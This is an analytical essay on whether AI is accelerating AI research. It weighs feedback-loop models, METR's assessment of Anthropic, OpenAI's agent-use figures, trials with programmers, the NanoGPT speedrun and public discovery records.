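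Better algorithms could also reduce the compute that experiments need. Suppose a company pauses its efforts to build larger models, and new methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. With the same chips, it can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on such models. Both inputs double, so total research effort doubles whatever σ is, and an explosion again requires only that r exceeds 1.

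Experimenting on models of fixed ability avoids the bottleneck only if the resulting methods also improve much more capable models. They may not, since there is evidence that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. A company that tested the transformer only in small runs would have seen a modest benefit and might have chosen another architecture.

Experiments inside AI companies could reduce the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. Since that is expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If managers expected a small gain from doubling researchers alone but a large gain from doubling both, that would suggest researchers and compute are complements.

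### Data for models to learn from

A shortage of useful training data could also slow the feedback loop. AI might find a better learning method within days but still lack examples of the work it needs to learn.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how optimists expect AI to get around the data bottleneck. First, AI would become good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. Within a few months, it would produce practice material for the next generation of models, which would then find a way to learn as efficiently as people do. After that, AI could learn new kinds of work mostly from artificial data, needing only a little human data or real-world use to check the result.

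Parts of this already work. Checking a mathematical answer is often easier than finding one, so an AI model can write many problems, keep those whose solutions pass a check, and use them to train its successor. Developers also build virtual environments, much like video games, for reinforcement learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours with this kind of training.

AI research is a good place to start automating because computers can test code and the experts who can judge the rest work in the same building. A bottleneck is more likely in work where success is slow or hard to judge. A model can learn chess by playing billions of games, but nobody can run billions of companies to learn which management decisions work. Some AI research has the same problem, since it may take months and a large training run to find out whether an approach was the right one to pursue.

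The optimistic account also relies on a discovery nobody has made yet. According to Transformer, AI will probably need new paradigms before it can learn as much as people do from a few examples. If AI researchers find one early, scarce data will matter much less, but otherwise any acceleration may stay narrow.

Data could already matter more than the usual accounts of algorithmic progress suggest. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". He thinks much of what looks like better algorithms comes from removing poor text from the training set and paying for expert examples. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that most algorithmic progress instead lets models get more out of the same data. If so, a data shortage would matter less.

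If Millidge is right, past estimates of r may be too high. They leave out spending on data because hardly anyone has published figures for it, but that spending would be part of the effort that produced the gains. If it grew faster than the rest of the research budget, total effort grew faster than the effort counted in the estimates.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on the kind of data. Developers can probably benefit from filtering out bad text only once. It is easier to expand the supply of tasks and environments for later training, and Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design them. Data is therefore a more serious obstacle to a broad explosion than to an acceleration confined to AI research.

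### The strength of the whole loop

Even a good estimate of r would describe only part of the feedback while people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the whole loop, which has to exceed 1 for an intelligence explosion, by multiplying r by the effect of AI capability on research effort and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. They set r at 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year.

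The link from efficiency to capability is the best measured of the three. Across many models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency does the same. That assumption would fail if new methods help mainly in larger training runs, because better algorithms would then add less capability than extra chips.

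If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when those 4.5 points at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured the increase directly. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code, and when studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. By the time of Opus 4.8, the score had risen 16 points, and Anthropic's staff had estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If each point raised productivity by the same percentage, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be about 9% per point.

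At 9% per point, the strength of the loop is a little under 0.6, so it would need to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think even this figure is too favourable, because staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them and staff time is only one input to research. In METR's note, the two economists who could not rule out a long acceleration describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

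A different calculation in the paper shows how much AI labour a self-sustaining loop might need. Older data suggest that a one-point gain on the index is worth as much to a user as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If running AI researchers takes up 10% of research spending, each point adds only about 3% to research effort at the upper end of that range (10% of 30%). To reach the 15% threshold, AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending. At the lower end, a company would have to spend its whole research budget on them just to reach the threshold.

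An r above 1 would lower the requirement, and the range comes from 2023 data on much weaker models. But AI companies could publish the relevant number, which is the share of research spending that goes on running AI. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for coding shows how quickly this can change, although the company did not give the starting level.

### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

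The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) is considerably more sceptical, arguing in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but he sees no evidence of an explosion soon. His main reason is that returns diminish at several stages, so a large improvement on a test brings a smaller gain in research, which brings a still smaller gain in the next model.

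Naam charts the strength of the loop using the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which a loop five to ten times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With their other figures unchanged, a strength in that range means AI made research as a whole only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16-point rise.

An estimate of that size is easy to justify. Researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing models, according to a 2024 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gains at 1.4- to twofold, and a twofold gain would raise total effort about 1.26-fold. Together, these two results almost exactly match Naam's range.

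The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. A strength of 1 or more means that the loop sustains itself.

| Gain in staff productivity | Labour's share of research | r | Strength of the loop | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | All | 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 4-fold | One third | 1 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 2-fold | One third | 1 | 0.09 | 10.7 times |
| 4-fold | One third | 2.1 | 0.39 | 2.5 times |
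| 4-fold | All | 2.1 | 1.18 | None |

Naam's conclusion is therefore reasonable for r near 1 and a workforce that contributes a third of research effort. It is much weaker if efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho's recent estimate suggests. An r of 2.1 more than halves the gap, but the loop still falls well short unless AI also speeds up the parts of research that depend on compute.

The calculation also spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, but early coding agents helped little and later ones helped a lot. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added twice as much. With labour at one third and r at 2.1, the strength of the loop rises from 0.39 to 0.79, so it would need to become only about 1.3 times as strong to reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, as it did between earlier generations of models.

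Labour's share could also change. If AI researchers can replace many experiments, companies will spend more of their budgets on these researchers, and the loop will get stronger. If they can't, the cheaper workforce will account for a shrinking share of spending, and the loop will weaken. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether AI researchers can replace many experiments.

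Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That claim became harder to defend in November, when METR studied Anthropic and attributed most of a recent acceleration there to AI. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Whether more copies make up for weak feedback

The calibration includes only gains from more capable AI and leaves out the extra copies that better algorithms let a company run. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that this second feedback loop could push the total above 1 even if the main loop is below 1 on its own.

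The strength of an intelligence explosion depends on how much additional AI copies contribute to research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that they help a team get through many problems quickly but add little to its ability to solve harder ones. He finds that the gains on hard problems shrink very fast as the number of agents grows and may stop altogether. This corresponds to a low λ in the growth models, while some forecasts of an explosion assume a much higher value.

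METR's work on NanoGPT, a public project to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives similar results. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to apple-picking, since the agents quickly found the easy improvements and then little more. The agents' results come from a single run on one small task, so they are weak evidence about research on frontier models.

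The comparison with mathematics gives more reason to expect rapid progress in AI research. In a passage quoted in the November Noahpinion post, Dwarkesh Patel points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, yet one has since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI could become good at AI research just as suddenly, because it also rewards great persistence in collecting easy gains. But a new training method, unlike a proof, has to be tested in a training run. Even if AI became as good at inventing methods as it is at proving theorems, it would still need chips to test them.

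## What has been measured inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Most estimates of the feedback loop rely on public data, which leave out unreleased models and most of what companies spend on running AI for their own researchers. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of this missing information, and OpenAI published figures on how much its researchers use AI agents. The data make a substantial speed-up at Anthropic likely, but there is weaker evidence on how much of the speed-up AI caused and how long it can continue.

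### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck was likely to stop it.

METR saw a great deal of private data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, according to extracts published by Zvi Mowshowitz. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a few requests for data. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown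 calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access to their models.

METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3, a range that reflects the team's judgement and is wider than the statistical margin of error on the test scores. Some team members disagreed with the conclusion. A marked acceleration was surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute.

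### How test scores become a rate of progress

The public part of METR's case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd thinks it probably contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, while Epoch's own version depends more on progress in advanced mathematics. He focuses mostly on Anthropic's index because he thinks agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

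An analyst can measure the rate of progress by plotting each model's score against its date and fitting a line, whose slope is the number of points gained per year. METR found that Anthropic's rate on the index after October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The measured acceleration depends on where the analyst places the bend in the trend line. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated the acceleration for several possible dates. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the growth rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3-fold, because the later slope was then based on very few models.

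One exceptional model can therefore be mistaken for a faster trend. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year and a new model adds a one-time extra 8 points. The line looks steep for a few months, then returns to its earlier slope if ordinary progress resumes. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that Mythos was such a jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

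Three unreleased models help test the explanation that Mythos was a single jump. Anthropic finished training them, under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical report on its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. If Mythos had been a single jump, later models should have lowered the estimate, so Mowshowitz thinks the higher figure rules out that explanation. A second jump could have produced the same pattern, but two jumps within a year would themselves amount to faster progress for that year.

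The baseline is a more serious problem. METR gives reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20% higher than the measured baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. New methods can also raise the pace, as reasoning models did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures and attributed it to those models.

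The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress on long, ill-defined work may have been slower. But the index may also underestimate progress. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and scores on the index have sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

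METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but steady growth can't explain why scores began to rise more steeply. The cause must be better methods or data, which could come from AI assistance, more staff, more experiments or a lucky discovery.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, according to Infobae. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6. AI's share was probably smaller at the start, since METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

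The 80% figure is METR's judgement, based on interviews, surveys and internal records, because nobody has compared Anthropic with a version of itself working without AI assistance. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

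Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the downsides. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

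His reason for secrecy is plausible, but the secrecy hides the evidence that outsiders would most need to judge the cause. That doesn't mean the published conclusion is exaggerated. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and, according to KSL, found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

Dean Ball reports in Hyperdimensional that sceptics of the redacted report included David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. The objections he collected were that the report lacked empirical rigour and that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

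Ball develops the second objection himself. Besides training models, Anthropic uses compute to run the AI systems that write its software, design experiments, produce artificial training data and analyse results. Every leading company has enormously expanded such use since METR's baseline period. This is compatible with METR's attribution, because running more AI agents is one way AI contributes to research. But part of the acceleration may have come from using more chips, which would make it weaker evidence that the feedback can sustain itself.

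Ball also asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks". He suspects that human researchers usually do, guided by goals that managers have set. METR's interviews support him, since staff said AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. People can still set the direction of a laboratory whose progress has doubled.

Anthropic has since declared that it meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires progress, for reasons plausibly connected with AI, at twice the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that the company can meet it by either observing or expecting such progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its determination, in a stock market filing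 of 10 November, on what it expected "from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The determination is partly a forecast by the company METR studied, so it adds little independent support to METR's measurement.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as they had in 2021 to 2024. Research sped up by less than that, because coding is only part of research and some of the new code may be worth little. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much faster research became, but not all of his colleagues agree with his estimate.

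Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them only with coding. In his simplest model, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of the amount of other work. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8-fold.

That model fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, at 1. Kwa then tried other values, and the estimate barely changed.

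| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8-fold |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9-fold |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers have little use for more of it and move their time elsewhere. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extraordinarily fast, which would also have freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same eightfold rise. The two effects almost cancel. Anthropic could narrow the range further by measuring how its researchers now divide their time.

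An eightfold rise is also evidence against the idea that work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would free only the half of a researcher's time that goes to coding. Researchers could then do at most twice as much other work, and so produce at most twice as much useful code.

The weak point is the word "useful", because Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most advances their research. They may instead write extra code because it has become easy or enjoyable. His examples from METR include a project-dependency web page that nobody would have built by hand. One reader commented on Kwa's post that they test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often. In that case, much of the extra code brings little progress.

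AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If we adjust for this using a middle value of 1.8, Anthropic's real output of code rose about 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code, this implies that researcher output rose 1.8- to 2.1-fold.

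Wordiness probably doesn't explain most of the rise. AI already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, yet code per person rose to 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa estimates that coding agents produce a gain of about 2.5-fold. That is reasonable for the spring of 2026, but low-value code could make the estimate too high, and any help that AI gives with other work would make it too low.

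### Why staff estimates run higher

Anthropic's staff report much larger figures. In November 2025, heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold, according to a thread quoted by the forum commenter wunan. By March 2026, the median in a company survey was fourfold. By October, users of the most capable internal model reported an average gain of about 12-fold, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

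METR considered the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, according to Infobae. It came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and one person's speed-up is not the same as a speed-up for the whole company. For example, an employee may truthfully report a 12-fold speed-up if AI builds a dashboard in one hour instead of 12, but research has hardly advanced if nobody would otherwise have built the dashboard.

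In a survey of technical workers that was not limited to one company, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced. The 1.4- to twofold gains mentioned earlier were gains in value. Even those estimates depend on people imagining how they would have worked without AI, which earlier METR research found they do poorly.

More formal surveys inside Anthropic have had problems too. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

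METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on other evidence. Anthropic was using its staff's answers here to show that AI could *not* yet do something, so unreliable surveys can mislead in either direction. METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, its own assessment suggested that this was already happening.

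### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a perfect measurement of how much AI helps researchers would overstate how much it speeds up progress in Anthropic's models, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, and training compute has not accelerated, so for overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must become more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in research labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithmic progress.

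The table shows the results of applying this reasoning to the estimates of staff productivity, assuming that training compute grows fourfold a year and that algorithmic efficiency would grow sixfold a year without AI's help.

| Gain in researcher output | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Kwa, spring 2026) | 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| 4-fold (staff survey, March 2026) | 2 times | 1.6 times |
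| 6-fold (staff using Mythos 5) | 2.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 7.7-fold | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 12-fold (Slack polls, October 2026) | 3.5 times | 2.4 times |

Kwa's estimate therefore supports only a modest acceleration, at the bottom of METR's range. This helps explain why Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling its progress, even though each contributor was already producing more than five times as much code. For progress to double by October, AI would have had to become about three times as helpful in a few months or help substantially with work other than coding, or other causes would have had to contribute more than METR thinks.

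Cotra first estimates the necessary gain at four- to ninefold, then raises it to perhaps tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12-fold figure from Slack. The agreement can't confirm that AI caused most of the doubling, because her estimate assumes that it did. METR also puts almost no weight on the polls.

### OpenAI's figures on the use of agents

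OpenAI says its coding agents can now complete clearly specified research tasks that would take an experienced person several days, a milestone it calls an "automated research intern" (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). Its figures show how much its researchers use these agents, which is a poor measure of how much they speed up research.

OpenAI says that by June 2026, the median user in its research department was producing 56 times as much text and code with the company's agents as in November 2025. If research had sped up by the same factor, a year's work would have taken less than a week.

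OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, gives another measure of volume. By mid-August, the company's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, treats this as more than three days of research output per human day. Jungco is more cautious about equating it with three extra researchers. That caution is justified, because an agent also uses up agent-workdays on tasks it fails.

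### What a doubled pace implies about the feedback loop

A feedback loop can double the pace of progress even if it is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose outside resources, such as new chips and staff, produce one unit of progress. Better AI then makes research more productive and adds half a unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on. The total approaches 2, so the pace doubles and stays there. This loop has a strength of 0.5, and it would need a strength of 1 to sustain itself. More generally, a loop of strength *s* below 1 eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*).

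METR's central figures imply that AI multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.7, as a strength of 0.4 would. The wider range corresponds to strengths between 0.2 and 0.6, which are mostly above Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 and all well below 1.

But the calculation assumes that the pace has settled, and it may still be rising. A loop stronger than 1 would also double the pace at some point, then keep raising it. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish a settled pace from a rising one, especially when METR can't rule out a true acceleration as small as 1.3 times or as large as 3 times.

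The two kinds of feedback loop would produce different results if outside resources grew more slowly. At a strength of 0.5, feedback only multiplies the growth that comes from chips and staff, so halving that growth would eventually halve the pace of progress. At a strength above 1, progress could keep speeding up anyway. Anthropic has not been through such a slowdown. Its spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and under those conditions either kind of loop would produce rapid progress.

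METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no significant evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Its assessment also extends only to late 2027, before Todd expects growth in chips to slow.

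The loop can get stronger in the meantime, because each new task that AI can finish alone removes some of the human work that now slows the loop. Compute for experiments would still limit it.

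## Trials with programmers and public records of discovery

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment, so outsiders can't check it, but they can check trials with programmers, data on the software programmers produce, and public records of discoveries. These sources show that AI has greatly increased how much code people write but has had a much smaller effect on finished software. In mathematics, AI had made few notable discoveries by early 2025, but in 2026 it helped solve several well-known open problems.

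### METR's randomized trials

In early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down, at least on projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The tasks took two hours on average and came from large open-source projects on which the programmers had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

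The programmers described each task before the coin toss, so AI couldn't improve the result just by producing longer code or breaking the work into more pieces. But the slowdown applies to people who knew their projects very well and mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now long out of date. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured still gives a reason to doubt the large gains that staff at AI companies report.

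METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Participants | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 programmers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

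Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR thinks the raw results probably understate how much AI helped. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and not change the rest. AI would then save 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the programmer holds back three of those four tasks from the trial, it covers 14 hours of work, AI saves one hour, and the measured saving is only 7%. This problem also affected the first trial to some extent. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he did not submit tasks that seemed too important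 or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Programmers had also begun to run several AI agents at once and do other work while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed programmers up but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, which fewer people might refuse.

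A randomized trial is the best way to show that AI caused a change, but fewer people will agree to work without AI as it becomes more useful. The models also improve during the trial. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure how long programmers take to finish a task, which is only one factor in how fast AI research moves.

### From more code to finished software

Studies without random assignment can follow many more programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 programmers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for review. The average active programmer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

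AI may not explain the whole increase in output. The researchers compared each programmer's output before and after the programmer adopted AI, and allowed for wider trends by using coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from a company-wide trend, which could include further effects of AI. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, with wide margins of error, but they probably understate a gain that grows with use.

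The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the programmers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% figure is statistically uncertain. This difference may help explain why METR's first trial, which used mature projects, found no benefit.

Reviewing became harder to keep up with. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests. By the end, at least one person reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The company did not reverse changes more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but that figure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

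Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of software development. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

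| Output | Level after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

AI often writes longer code than people do, which inflates the first figure but can't explain the drop from commits to releases. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still do much of the work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. The autocomplete results best fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows.

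By their estimates, even unlimited free code would raise releases by less than 10% if people still did all the later work. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised releases by 20%, so they probably help with some of the later stages too. Demirer and colleagues likewise conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages as AI improves. Among early users of the coding agent Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the increase came from better models and not just from practice.

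The number of releases is an imperfect measure of useful output, because each release might contain more improvements than before. But app store data show little sign of a large gain that release counts miss. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings for new apps stayed roughly the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may have no time for more apps.

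AI research also involves several stages between writing code and improving a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses AI to search for better algorithms, made one important calculation in the company's Gemini models 23% faster, but this reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%. Researchers can also run many more experiments without finding many more methods worth using.

Poor code can also create extra work at later stages. According to METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic checks in one popular coding test. The two output studies cover people with a wide range of experience, and the most active programmers on GitHub gained 62% from agents, compared with 217% for the least active. Researchers at leading AI companies may be more like the most active programmers, though they also have access to better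 models.

### A public contest to train a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun resembles AI research more closely than ordinary programming does. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup.

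METR (2026) classified the records in April. It counted a record as an AI contribution if the contest's official history credited an AI agent. It also rated how original each idea was and noted whether the contributor had invented it, adapted it or taken it directly from existing work. Only four records credited AI, all since late 2025, and each time a person shared the credit. None involved a deep new idea, although one agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

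Most of the contest's speedup came from shallow and moderate ideas. METR found that together they made training about 21 times faster, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. AI that produced many modest improvements could therefore contribute a great deal, though small improvements may not work in larger models. The contest's best-known contribution to large models, a training method called Muon, was a breakthrough by human researchers. The four AI records were similar in depth to recent human ones, and four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas.

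The official history lists only successes and doesn't show how many AI attempts failed, how much computing they used or how closely people guided them. In July, METR (2026) therefore ran AI agents on the contest without human help and recorded the full cost. It measured each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement and above which a person is better value.

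The agents' horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. A 1% speedup takes about $2,500 of human labour, so even the longest horizon corresponds to a gain of only a little over 1%. The apparent gains by the older models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR tested them again, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. That fits the idea that research needs compute as well as labour, though METR thinks its agents ran experiments inefficiently.

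More recent models have done much better on a related task. The AI company Prime Intellect asked agents to cut the number of training steps from a starting point of 3,290, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap, and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5 had closed only 41% after one day and took nearly nine days to reach its best result, so it kept improving for much longer than a quick search for easy gains would. It still fell short of the human record, and matching what people have already done is easier than going beyond it, especially if a model has seen their methods in its training data.

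### Discoveries up to August 2026

If AI is speeding up research in general, the total number of discoveries should eventually rise faster, whether people or AI get the credit. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records up to August. It found that discovery had accelerated sharply in computer security and somewhat in mathematics, but not clearly in algorithms.

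The security records are counts of vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit. The last column compares the 2026 rate with the 2025 rate, rather than the totals, because 2026 is incomplete.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 times |
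| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

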